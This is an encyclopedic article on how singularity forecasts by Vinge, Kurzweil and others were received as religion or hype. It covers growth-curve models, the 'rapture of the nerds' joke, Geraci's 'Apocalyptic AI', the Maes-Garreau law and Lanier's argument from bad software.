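# The Reception of Singularity Claims as Religion or Hype

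## What the singularity forecasts claimed

The technological singularity is a predicted time when smarter-than-human intelligence makes change so fast or so strange that nobody can foresee what comes next. The idea goes back to the 1950s, but it became a public controversy only in the 1990s and 2000s, largely because of two Americans. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) told a NASA symposium in *Technological Singularity* that greater-than-human intelligence would probably arrive within thirty years. In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) added a timetable, dozens of graphs and a promise of radically longer life. Many scientists, engineers and journalists replied that this was religion in technical language, or hype based on badly extrapolated curves. The critics were answering several different claims, because the word "singularity" had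 come to cover more than one.

### Three claims under one name

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann, a founder of modern computing, spoke of ever faster technical progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. He reasoned that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Vinge combined the two ideas. He thought von Neumann had meant only faster ordinary progress, which without superhuman minds would bring no more than "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

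Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, cleared up confusion about the singularity in an article for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He identified three schools of thought and separated a moderate core claim from a strong one in each.

Kurzweil belongs to the accelerating change school. Its core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change in the near future. In the strong version, progress follows curves so smooth that forecasters can predict when particular inventions, including AI, will arrive.

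Vinge's school is called the event horizon, after the boundary around a black hole past which an outside observer cannot see. It holds that human brains produced all past progress, so a future produced by better brains will differ in kind. The strong version holds that this future is wholly unpredictable, because anyone who could work out what a smarter mind would do would have to be as smart as that mind. Yudkowsky's example is that you would have to play chess as well as IBM's Deep Blue to know where it would move.

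Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence explosion school. It holds that if technology can improve intelligence, the improved intelligence can create better technology, which can improve intelligence again. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until intelligence far exceeds the human level and reaches physical limits.

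The three core claims support one another, but their strong versions, as Yudkowsky pointed out, tend to contradict one another. For example, someone might extend today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI. Such a forecast is impossible on the strong event-horizon view, and on the strong explosion view it predicts progress that is far too slow, because minds running at transistor speed would outpace the old trend.

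Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* listed nine meanings of the term, though it also found three main groups. Sandberg added that data on the historical pace of change can probably neither support nor dispute the event horizon or the intelligence explosion. Critics often refuted one of the three main ideas and believed they had refuted them all. Good did not base his argument on a curve, so showing that some curve is flattening does not refute it. An argument that no machine will ever think would, if it works, rule out machine superintelligence but not accelerating change.

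Treating the three claims as one was partly excusable, because Kurzweil's book draws on all of them and quotes von Neumann, Vinge and Good within a few pages. Vinge and Kurzweil also both needed the trend in hardware to date the intelligence explosion. Without that trend, the argument for an intelligence explosion still stands, but there is no basis for saying it is due by 2030 or 2045.

### Vinge's window

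Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large computer networks that "wake up" along with their users, interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depended on hardware, and Vinge based his thirty-year forecast on its steady improvement over the previous decades. The writer Charles Platt had remarked that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

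Vinge's window covers only the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. He expected the rest to follow almost at once, with humanity in a "Posthuman era" a month or two later, or even a day or two. Later writers would call this a fast takeoff, where takeoff means the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. He admitted that he had only analogies for what would come next, chiefly the rise of humankind among the animals. He thought science-fiction writers had noticed the difficulty first, when their careful extrapolations kept running into "an opaque wall across the future".

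Vinge also described how his forecast could fail. In 1992, some researchers estimated that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power, while others thought single neurons were so capable that the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If the second group was right, Vinge expected hardware curves to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would fail to automate the design work that further improvement required. The world would have very powerful hardware, but no machine would ever wake up. If the forecast came true, he thought human extinction was possible, and he would have preferred to watch from a thousand years away.

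### Moore's law and the law of accelerating returns

The steady hardware trend is known as Moore's law. In the mid-1970s, Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel noted that engineers could fit twice as many transistors on a chip every twenty-four months. This observation applies to one way of making computers, and the trend must end because a transistor cannot be smaller than the atoms it is made of. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) expected it to end by 2019.

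He did not think it would matter, because his own law is much broader. It holds that technological progress as a whole grows exponentially. He argued that each stage of technology supplies the tools for building the next, so progress speeds up, and that a technology that works attracts more money, so the rate of growth itself grows. When a method exhausts its potential, he claimed, engineers move to another and the overall rise continues.

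Kurzweil's best evidence was a graph of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century, showing how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law applied only to the fifth, but speed per dollar rose at an increasing rate through all five. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth technology.

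For computing, this is a serious argument, and a critic who says only that Moore's law must end has not answered it. The argument is much weaker when extended to all technology. Kurzweil held that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. Calculations per dollar are easy to count, but "progress" has no agreed unit, and he measured it by the shrinking gaps between major inventions and evolutionary events. Sandberg warned that such fits can mislead because recent events are better documented and seem more dramatic than distant ones, and because an author can easily pick data points that suit the curve, intentionally or not.

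### Three kinds of growth

Much of the later argument depends on the differences between three growth curves. Exponential growth adds a constant proportion in each period. It has no ceiling but is finite at every date. In hyperbolic growth, the proportional rate rises with size, so the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Logistic growth, the S-curve, looks exponential at first, starts to slow at a midpoint and levels off at a ceiling.

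Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and reaches 2 after ten years. All three curves, including a logistic curve with a ceiling of 10, can pass through those two points.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 20 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 4 | infinite | 3.6 |
| 40 | 16 | – | 7.4 |
| 100 | 1,024 | – | just under 10 |

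The exponential doubles every ten years for ever. The hyperbola takes ten years to double the first time and half as long each time after that, so infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. An observer with only the first decade of measurements would have trouble telling the curves apart. The exponential and the logistic are still within four per cent of each other at year 15, but by year 100 they differ by a factor of about a hundred.

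The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the usual equation behind the first two. A quantity A, such as the capability of an AI system, grows at the rate k × A^r, where k is a constant. If r equals 1, growth is exponential. If r is even slightly above 1, growth is hyperbolic and A becomes infinite at a definite date. In this model, whether an intelligence explosion is hyperbolic depends on whether doubling a system's ability more than doubles the speed at which it improves.

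Kurzweil's computing curve is double exponential. Its doubling time shrinks, so it outgrows any ordinary exponential, but it never reaches infinity. Ord shows that such growth belongs to a narrow band between the exponential and the hyperbolic. It arises, for instance, when A grows at the rate A × log A. In Kurzweil's model the extra speed comes from spending on computers, which he assumed would grow at its own fixed rate. Sandberg found that assumption odd, since a richer and more knowledgeable society would presumably spend more on computing. If knowledge raised spending in any such way, the same equations would produce a true infinity.

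According to the blog post *singularity as phase transition* (2011), the appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book derives possible hyperbolic growth but sets it aside because "it is hard to imagine infinite knowledge, given apparently finite resources". In the main text, Kurzweil wrote that growth would look vertical to unenhanced people but remain finite, and in the *Epilogue* he estimated the capacity of the whole universe at about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second. He compared his singularity to a black hole's horizon, as a limit on what people can see from outside.

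The objection that nothing real can become infinite applies to almost none of the forecasts. Sandberg could name only one possible believer in infinite progress, the physicist Frank Tipler, and complained that the word "singularity" had led people to ignore the idea as unphysical. Ord doubts that anyone now working on models that reach infinity at a finite date expects this to happen; they expect the model to stop fitting before then. But Kurzweil's wording encouraged the misreading. He introduced the term with the function 1/x, which grows without limit as x nears zero, and in 2001 he wrote that growth would "appear to explode into infinity". *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his forecasts, still explains the name with a function that breaks down on its way to infinity, then turns immediately to Kurzweil's exponential trend, although an exponential has no point where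 this happens.

### Kurzweil's timetable

Kurzweil estimated that 10¹⁶ calculations per second would be enough computing power to reproduce what a human brain does. He said such hardware would be necessary but not sufficient. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, which means working out how it functions in enough detail to reproduce those functions in a machine.

| Date | What Kurzweil expected |
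|---|---|
| About 2010 | Supercomputers match the computing power of a brain |
| About 2020 | A computer costing $1,000 does the same |
| Mid-2020s | Scientists have working models of the whole brain |
| Late 2020s | Nanobots, robots the size of blood cells, scan the brain from inside its capillaries |
| 2029 | A computer passes the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a person by conversation |
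| End of the 2030s | Uploading succeeds: engineers copy a person's mind into a computer |
| 2045 | The singularity |

Kurzweil dated the singularity to 2045 by estimating when computing hardware would far exceed the combined power of all human brains. He put that power at 10²⁶ calculations per second, based on ten billion brains at 10¹⁶ each. He expected the world to spend a trillion dollars a year on computing by 2030, and $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s. One year's purchases would then provide 10³⁵ calculations per second, a billion times the power of all human brains, and he judged that change profound enough to call it the singularity. A threshold of a million or a trillion times would have given a different year. He also expected machines to redesign themselves faster and faster, but his calculation has no separate term for this.

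Kurzweil's takeoff is also much slower than Vinge's. He put sixteen years between the first human-level machine and the singularity, and expected people to merge with their machines during that time through billions of nanobots in the brain. He thought uploading would mostly happen this way, through a gradual transfer that the person never quite noticed. Vinge had imagined humanity losing its central place, but Kurzweil insisted that civilisation after the singularity would still be human.

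In the predicted future, people would also not need to die. Kurzweil called disease and death at any age "a calamity" and advised his own generation to stay healthy long enough for biotechnology, and then nanotechnology, to save them. In an explanatory dialogue, *So what is the singularity?*, Kurzweil (2005) expected biotechnology to peak in the 2010s, when doctors would be able to overcome most major diseases and dramatically slow ageing. This did not happen in that decade.

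### Where a critic could attack

Kurzweil answered fourteen criticisms in the last chapter of his book, among them that exponential trends run out of resources, that software lags behind hardware, and that neurons are more complex than the models of them. The targets open to a critic come down to five, and a hit on one can leave the others standing:

- the data, since the law of accelerating returns needs a measure of progress in general, and people who list history's milestones choose and date them differently;
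- the extrapolation, since the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential;
- the step from computing power to intelligence, which in Kurzweil's plan depends on understanding the brain by the mid-2020s;
- the promise of immortality, which depends on nanobots and uploading, and which a believer in superhuman machines could give up without inconsistency;
- the motives of believers, since a person who hopes to live until the nanobots arrive has a reason to expect them soon.

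## The "rapture of the nerds" and the comparison with religion

Critics have attacked the motives of singularitarians, the people who expect a singularity and usually welcome it, since the 1990s, and some of the earliest attacks came from people who shared their hopes. The best-known attack is the phrase "the rapture of the nerds". Many American evangelicals expect Christ to lift true believers off the Earth in the Rapture and leave everyone else behind. The phrase implies that technologists who hope to upload their minds are waiting for something similar. Writers usually credit it to the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod. A New Zealand column, *the rapture of the nerds* (2009), guessed that he had meant to mock "breathless enthusiasm" for uploading. MacLeod did publish a version of the phrase in 1998, but by then the joke was already circulating among the people it mocked.

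### A joke from the inside

The Extropians were an online group of libertarian technology enthusiasts, active in the 1990s. According to *a double feature on the extropians*, the members included Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. They were transhumanists, who hold that technology can overcome the limits on human lifespan and ability. Officially, they rejected religion. In *The Extropian Principles*, their leader, More (1998), grouped them with the humanists as supporters of reason and progress.

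Other science-fiction readers were already mocking this kind of enthusiasm. SF Dictionary's *Singularity* records a 1994 satire that described it as an illness whose sufferers could no longer see the point of working in "doomed" industries such as microelectronics.

On 2 December 1996, Sandberg complained on the Extropians' mailing list about "singularity-worship". He wrote that too many members thought the singularity inevitable and easy, when it had no more real support than the inevitable dictatorship of the proletariat. Forste (1996) agreed the same day in *Singularity-worship*, but drew the comparison with Christianity rather than Marxism, writing of "the Rapture, er, I mean, Singularity". Forste added that the singularity really was just science fiction, since nobody agreed on what it was, when it would come or whether it would be good.

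The members argued about whether the idea would make people passive as much as about whether it was true. One warned that it could lead to "cultishness, and passivity". Yudkowsky (1996), who was seventeen, replied that he was doing all he could to find ways to raise human intelligence, because enhanced people would then solve the remaining problems. Another member, Peter McCluskey, found the idea one of the strongest motives he knew, because if the transition were sudden, one person might determine whether friendly or hostile machines came to dominate the future. Sandberg (1996) guessed that 95 per cent of people would instead freeze, because responsibility on that scale is frightening.

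Yudkowsky also denied that his belief came "from the tradition of the Apocalypse". His reasons were that he had found the work of a cleverer person, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, almost impossible to take in fully, and that he had noticed in designing software that greater ability in a field speeds up progress there. He expected the same in the field of raising intelligence. This reasoning is close to that of Good and Vinge and is not theological. But he also told his opponents that every argument they could muster came from a "merely human mind". If that were a good answer, no human could ever produce evidence against the singularity, and a belief held on those terms is hard to distinguish from faith, whatever its origin. Later that month Hara Ra (1996) took a passage of Yudkowsky's about the ethics of "Powers", the list's word for superhuman minds, replaced the word with "God",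 and found that the thread had become theology.

The label stuck to a faction, and in September 1997 Damien Sullivan, who signed himself The Low Golden Willow (1997), wrote of "the Rapturists here" and warned that most people would find their vision horrifying. He did not object to uploading itself, but he wanted a future in which the Amish could go on farming in Pennsylvania, and he distinguished stepping into a new world from "being sucked up" into it. Yudkowsky, then eighteen and later one of the most influential singularitarians, objected to the name, but in the same message he described a calculation in which AI systems reached infinite speed three years after they matched people. Sullivan asked whether he really did not believe in S-curves. Hardly any singularity forecast depends on a literal infinity, but this one apparently did.

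By the end of the decade the joke had reached the press. Williams (1999), in *On our way to the technorapture*, told readers of the business magazine *Red Herring* that Extropians "jokingly" used that name for the upheaval they expected by the 2030s. *The Singularity*, a page on Sandberg's own website (Transhuman Page), quoted a comic glossary that defined the singularity as "The Techno-Rapture". Williams took the joke more seriously than its inventors had. He thought the idea fitted a human "hardwiring" for religion, and he reviewed a new book by the roboticist Hans Moravec together with one about Americans waiting for the end of the world. He was also impressed by Moravec's last chapters, which made him feel he was receiving a message from the far side of the posthuman divide.

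### MacLeod's line and its afterlife

Ellen May Ngwethu, the narrator of MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), despises the Outwarders, people who have turned themselves into software. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* and Shalizi's *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds* both give the book's words as "the Rapture for nerds". Sullivan (2005) pointed out in *Which Singularity Don't You Want?* that the story proves the nerds correct, because their uploading works and produces minds that really are conscious. Readers who cite the line as MacLeod's verdict on the singularity overlook this.

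The version with "of the" spread in the 2000s under MacLeod's name. Gizmodo's *Kiss My Singularity, Says Author Rudy Rucker* reports that Rucker, another novelist, disliked "the rapture for nerds" and called it "a defensive move" that wrote believers off as maladjusted losers. The British novelist Charles Stross credited the phrase to MacLeod in an interview that Canavan (2008) quoted. Stross thought lazy writers had turned Vinge's idea into "magic pixie dust" that could do anything in a story. He then wrote a comic novel, *The Rapture of the Nerds*, with the Canadian writer Cory Doctorow. According to Publishers Weekly's *The Rapture of the Nerds*, posthumans in the novel dump digital junk on the people still living on Earth, and a Welsh potter must serve on a jury that decides which of it is safe to keep.

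In Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb's *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), readers asked where the title *The Rapture of the Nerds* came from. Stross replied that MacLeod said he had picked the phrase up elsewhere, but Stross had forgotten the original source, so the exchange does not identify who coined it. The two novelists felt little contempt for the Singularity. Doctorow described the book's attitude as "measured ambivalence", and Stross said he would find it "kind of cool" if everyone uploaded to "AI heaven" tomorrow.

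Doctorow had made a fuller comparison with religion in 2005 in *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, his interview with Kurzweil for a science-fiction magazine. He could not decide whether the singularity was a technical belief or a spiritual one. Kurzweil's health advice looked to him like a code of purity, in which living correctly keeps you alive until you can shed your body. He also saw a class of obstructive unbelievers in the regulators whom Kurzweil accused of delaying new medicines.

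In the interview, Doctorow also questioned Kurzweil's technical claims, without relying on the comparison with religion. Kurzweil's 1999 book had suggested that computers could evolve a working copy of a brain by generating many programs and keeping the best. Doctorow objected that evolution needs a test of fitness, and that nobody knows how a machine could score a trillion candidate brains for their likeness to a conscious mind. Kurzweil conceded that the earlier book contained "a sleight of hand" at this point, and said his new one replaced it with a detailed plan for reverse-engineering the brain.

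### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies at Manhattan College in New York, took the comparison furthest. He gave the name "Apocalyptic AI" to popular science that promises immortality through uploading. Its main texts are two books by Moravec and two by Kurzweil. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2010) compares these books with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world, including 2 Baruch, 4 Ezra, 1 Enoch, Paul's letters and the Book of Revelation. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson 2019) lists four shared features, shown in the first four rows below. The last row comes from Geraci's earlier article.

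| Feature | Ancient apocalyptic writing | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| A divided world | Good against evil | Mind against body, machine against biology |
| Alienation | Evil forces make good people suffer | Brains learn slowly, forget and die |
| A new world | God founds a kingdom free of evil | Intelligent machines fill the universe with thought |
| New bodies | The saved receive glorified, angelic bodies | People upload their minds and live as software |
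| Certainty | God has ordained the outcome, and it is near | Evolution and exponential progress guarantee it, and soon |

Geraci draws his evidence from Moravec's and Kurzweil's books. Moravec called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of a person's death. Both men expected future minds to resurrect the dead by simulating them closely enough. Kurzweil described his work as a "spiritual quest", wrote of a need for a new religion, and expected the universe to wake up as intelligence spread through it. The order of events also matches that of Revelation, in which Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God remakes the world. In the robotics books, technology produces a paradise on Earth before machines replace biological life.

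These parallels are real, but they apply to only part of the singularity literature. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not involve people getting new bodies. Kevin Warwick, a British roboticist whom Geraci puts in the same group, expected people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

The division between mind and body is also weaker than the table suggests. Sullivan argued in 2005 that the singularity is about "taking materialism seriously", since it treats bodies and brains as machines that people can understand and rebuild. Kurzweil told Doctorow that his particles change from week to week while their pattern changes only slowly, and that a good enough copy of the pattern would pass for him. This view allows a mind to move from one body to another without a soul that exists apart from matter, and the promise of new bodies requires only that such a move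 be possible.

Geraci also holds that belief in uploading and transcendent machines is the "result" of the apocalyptic ideas that pervade Western culture, and he supports this by comparison with Japan. In Shinto, spiritual power can reside in made objects as well as natural ones. Shinto priests held rites when Japanese factories introduced their first robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood. Geraci concludes that a society's religion affects how it receives robots. That is plausible, but Geraci is comparing Western forecasts with Japanese attitudes to machines already in use, which does not show that Moravec would have made different forecasts in Japan.

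Syed Mustafa Ali criticised Geraci for leaving race and colonialism out of his causal account. Geraci, in an introduction written with Simon Robinson, called Ali's essay powerful. Hughes (2012), who ran a transhumanist institute, accepted that his own movement had religious roots. He traced them back through the Enlightenment to millenarian belief, the expectation of a coming total transformation that will save or destroy those alive to see it.

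Geraci wrote that the promises matter "whether or not they are plausible", because popular science books affect public debate and research funding. He credited the books' writers with honesty about their spiritual aims. He did not offer the comparison with religion as a refutation, but journalists were less careful with it.

### The press in 2010 and 2011

Kurzweil was becoming a celebrity. *Rolling Stone* profiled him in February 2009 and quoted several of his opponents. That spring the Tribeca Film Festival accepted *Transcendent Man*, a documentary about him. It was one of 24 films chosen from more than 2,200, and its tickets sold out before general sale began.

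In June 2010 the Sunday business section of *The New York Times* published a long, admiring profile of Kurzweil. It reported that he "intends to live for hundreds of years" and to bring back his dead father. It also described the executives and investors competing for places on courses costing as much as $25,000 at Singularity University, which he had founded in California with help from Google's founders. It cited one sceptic, the physicist Jonathan Huebner, who thought innovation had peaked in 1873 or 1916, depending on the measure.

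*Time* followed in February 2011 with a cover that gave 2045 as the year man becomes immortal. Lev Grossman, who wrote the cover story, admitted to an "intellectual gag reflex" at the idea but told readers to treat it as a serious hypothesis. The cover line misreported Kurzweil's forecast by attaching his best-known date to immortality, his least supported promise. He had chosen 2045 by comparing the power of computers with that of all human brains, and he expected the first successful mind uploads years earlier.

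The science journalist John Horgan had already answered the *Times*. In Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, he called the movement a "cult", its central event the "rapture of the geeks" and its annual conference "a revival meeting for the faithful". He also thought Huebner "as kooky as Kurzweil". Horgan mainly objected to the newspaper's suggestion that an idea deserves respect because accomplished people believe it. He knew accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, he wrote, and their faith did not make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible. This is a fair answer to an argument from authority, and it would be equally fair if the authority were a famous sceptic.

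Horgan based his positive case on medicine and biology. Ten years after scientists drafted the human genome, *The New York Times* was reporting little medical benefit, and trials of Alzheimer's drugs kept failing. That was strong evidence against Kurzweil's timetable for conquering disease. But Horgan wrote that "all the predictions" entail both superintelligence and immortality, and so treated disappointing medicine as evidence against intelligent machines. AI has since improved enormously, though nobody has come near the lifespans Kurzweil promised.

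Horgan ended by guessing that Kurzweil might have stopped believing and now said these things to sell books, courses and health supplements. That guess is hard to reconcile with the charge of faith, and neither faith nor a wish to make money affects whether the curves are right. Horgan later interviewed Yudkowsky at length for Scientific American, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, and opened by comparing him with a leading geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead.

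### What a resemblance can prove

Some singularitarians rejected the comparison outright. *Will the "Geek Rapture" Nonsense Ever Stop?*, by the pseudonymous campaigner Singularity Utopia (2011), responded to the novelist William Gibson, who had spoken of a "Geek Rapture". "For me the Singularity is the opposite of religion," the campaigner wrote, because it puts confidence in human skill rather than in supernatural powers. The campaigner wrote that technological utopia "may be heavenly but it is not heaven", and argued that a shared trait does not make two things the same, since cheetahs and cars are both fast but a car is not a cheetah.

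This reasoning is sound, because two beliefs can resemble each other when only one is true, and a belief that began in hope can still be correct. The setting of Geraci and Robinson's symposium happens to illustrate the point. Its essays came from a conference in the English town of Bedford, on the grounds of the Panacea Society, whose members had believed that the Garden of Eden was there. The society followed the prophecies of Joanna Southcott, who died in 1814 believing that she was miraculously pregnant. Her doctors performed an autopsy and found no child, which showed that she was mistaken without any comparison to other prophets.

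The comparison is also too broad to help readers decide which forecasts to doubt. Apocalyptic writing contains both salvation and destruction, so a critic can match it equally to Kurzweil's hopes and to Vinge's fear of human extinction. The engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published "rapture" essays in a 2008 special report, and critics have lately applied the comparison to AI companies.

A comparison with religion can still apply a theological argument to singularity claims. The blog post *A Superlative Schema* (2007) argued that theologians had never managed to reconcile God's attributes, since a being able to do anything could hardly know everything in advance. The same objection would be decisive against a claim that technology could have unlimited power, but most singularity forecasts claim only powers far beyond those of humans.

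The comparison is more useful for judging how much to trust the believers. Suppose that 80 in 100 people who long for immortality would announce a singularity if the evidence for it were good, and 70 in 100 would announce it if the evidence were poor. Hearing one of them announce it should then raise a listener's odds that the evidence is good by a factor of only 80/70, or about 1.14. If the rates among people with nothing to gain were 80 and 10 in 100, the factor would be 8. The believers' hopes therefore give a sceptic a reason to ignore their confidence and their number. The sceptic still has to assess evidence that a stranger can check, such as Kurzweil's graph of calculating machines.

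Singularity Utopia's article shows why such caution is reasonable. Singularity Utopia anticipates a time when people will live forever, travel to any planet and make any product at home for free, but the article offers no evidence that any of this is coming. It attributes critics' doubts to "intellectual poverty".

### Do forecasters date the event before their own deaths?

One version of the charge is testable. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, remarked that people who predict a utopian future "always predict that it is going to happen before they die". He called this the Maes-Garreau law. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had noticed that colleagues who forecast uploading tended to predict it would happen just within their own expected lifetimes, and the journalist Joel Garreau had noticed something similar. If the law held, it would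 be good evidence that forecasters were basing their dates on hope.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the Maes–Garreau law in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). Under the law, predicted dates for human-level AI should bunch just before the forecasters' expected deaths. They used 257 predictions about AI that researchers for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had gathered from the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Only twelve, or 22 per cent of those they could test, fell within five years before or after the forecaster's expected death.

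They did find that more than a third of the forecasts put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the date of writing, and that experts and amateurs showed the same pattern. A forecast at that distance can excite an audience without soon being proved wrong. That is a reason to distrust the dates, but fear of death does not explain the pattern.

The result refutes the law for forecasts of human-level AI in general, but it is weaker evidence about people who expect to be rescued themselves. Many of the writers behind the 95 forecasts had no wish to upload their minds, whereas Maes had looked at people who hoped to. A small group of hopeful forecasters could follow the law without the pattern being visible in the larger sample.

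Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity in 2045 is an obvious candidate for wishful thinking. He was born in 1948, so he would be 97 that year, beyond an ordinary lifespan but within reach if his health programme worked. Hope could have influenced the date because he chose the threshold that fixed it, a billion times the power of all human brains. His figures imply that computing power per dollar doubles roughly every nine months, so a threshold of a trillion would have moved the date to about 2052, when he would be 104, and a threshold of a million would have moved it to the late 2030s. This does not show that he picked the threshold to suit his age, but he gave no argument that would rule it out.

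## Jaron Lanier, Mitch Kapor and the argument from bad software

Kurzweil's graph of calculating machines covered only hardware. A critic could accept the graph and still doubt that the machines would ever become intelligent, because nobody had a comparable graph for software. Jaron Lanier, a musician, computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, made that argument in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), an essay for the science website Edge.

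### "Cybernetic totalism"

Lanier criticised the outlook of his own friends and colleagues, which he called "cybernetic totalism". Cybernetics is the study of systems that regulate themselves through feedback, as a thermostat does. He admired it as a metaphor but objected to people who treated it as the only one.

Lanier attributed six beliefs to them. The first four are philosophical: that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality, that people are nothing more than such patterns, that subjective experience is unreal or unimportant, and that something like Darwinian evolution explains all creativity and culture. The fifth is that Moore's law will improve the quality of computing as well as the quantity. The sixth is that computers will soon overwhelm everything else, perhaps around 2020, after which human life will be impossible or unrecognisable. In *A harrumph at the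 Singularity*, posted to the Extropians' mailing list, Fehlinger (2000) told the other members that Lanier was attacking what they called "Singularitarian thinking".

Lanier called the sixth belief an eschatology, a doctrine about the end of the world, and compared the whole outlook with Marxism because both claimed to know where history must lead. But he asked readers to judge his technical case against the sixth belief separately from his views on the other five. Someone who thinks people are patterns of information can still agree with him that those who predicted a machine takeover had confused ideal computers with real ones.

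### Why faster machines ran slower programs

Lanier accepted the hardware forecast. He thought a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about thirty years, and that it was reasonable to wonder whether such a machine could do whatever his brain did. But he doubted that anyone could write the programs it would need.

Lanier's example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them. Around 1990 it took an hour. By 2000 his laptop was far faster and held far more, yet the program had to run overnight.

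The work a program does often grows faster than its data. If a program must compare every file with every other file, twice as many files means about four times as many comparisons, so when storage and processor speed both double, the job takes twice as long. After ten such doublings it takes about a thousand times as long. The parts of a computer also improve at different rates. Disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to disks, which created a bottleneck.

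Lanier blamed "brittleness" for much of the rest. One wrong character can stop a program from running, whereas most physical objects bend before they break. Larger programs contain more old code written for other circumstances, and small incompatibilities between the pieces multiply. Programmers hurrying to keep up with new hardware take shortcuts that make this worse.

Lanier thought these problems also stood in the way of an intelligence explosion. If computers are to design their own successors, somebody has to write the first program that can do so, and he saw "absolutely no evidence" that people could. Some of his colleagues hoped that software would evolve by itself, and that a neural network, a program that learns from examples, might grow large enough to rewrite its own operating system. Lanier replied that in every known case, the parts of a system that can change fast cannot change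 much. Germs quickly evolve resistance to drugs, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

The indexing example is weaker evidence than it seems because the new laptop held far more files, so the program did more work overnight than the old one had done in an hour. Lanier also conceded that speech recognition and translation had improved. His conclusion assumed that software would keep improving as slowly as it had over the previous fifty years. This was also an extrapolation, based on much less data than Kurzweil had for hardware.

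Kurzweil answered on the same website. In *One Half an Argument* he accepted Lanier's objection to the third belief, about subjective experience. He took up brittleness in *Bet 1*, a written debate with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor in 2002. Kurzweil agreed that it was a "valid concern" and said that engineers could avoid it by copying nature. By his estimate, the human genome without its repeated sequences holds about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word. It still produces a brain with 100 trillion connections, because it specifies processes that start with partly random wiring and organise themselves through experience. This shows that a short description can produce a brain, but not that anyone can find the description quickly, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find it.

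### Bill Joy's fear

Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, accepted most of Kurzweil's forecast and was frightened by it. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), a cover story for *Wired*, he traced his unease to meeting Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a conference in autumn 1998. He feared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because their products might copy themselves, so that a few people could do damage that had once required an army. He wanted humanity to give up developing the most dangerous of these technologies.

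Joy expected that by 2030 people could build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which is close to Lanier's figure. Joy thought such machines would be powerful enough for Kurzweil's forecasts to come true. Lanier thought bad software would keep them from coming true, and joked that a Windows crash would save humanity from the robots. He called the maddening features of computers "the best insurance our species has".

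Lanier feared instead that if software stayed bad, biotechnology would stay expensive and only the very rich could buy something close to immortality. He thought they might become almost a separate species, while nearly everyone else worked to keep the world's computers running on "a planet of helpdesks". Both men had spent their careers building computer systems, so a reader in 2000 could not settle the matter by relying on expert opinion.

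### The bet between Kapor and Kurzweil

Kapor founded Lotus, whose spreadsheet helped make the personal computer a business tool. In 2002 he predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil bet that one would. It was the first bet on the Long Now Foundation's register of long-term bets. The stakes are $20,000, and *Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives Kapor's share as $10,000. If Kapor wins, the money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group he co-founded, and if Kurzweil wins, it goes to the Kurzweil Foundation.

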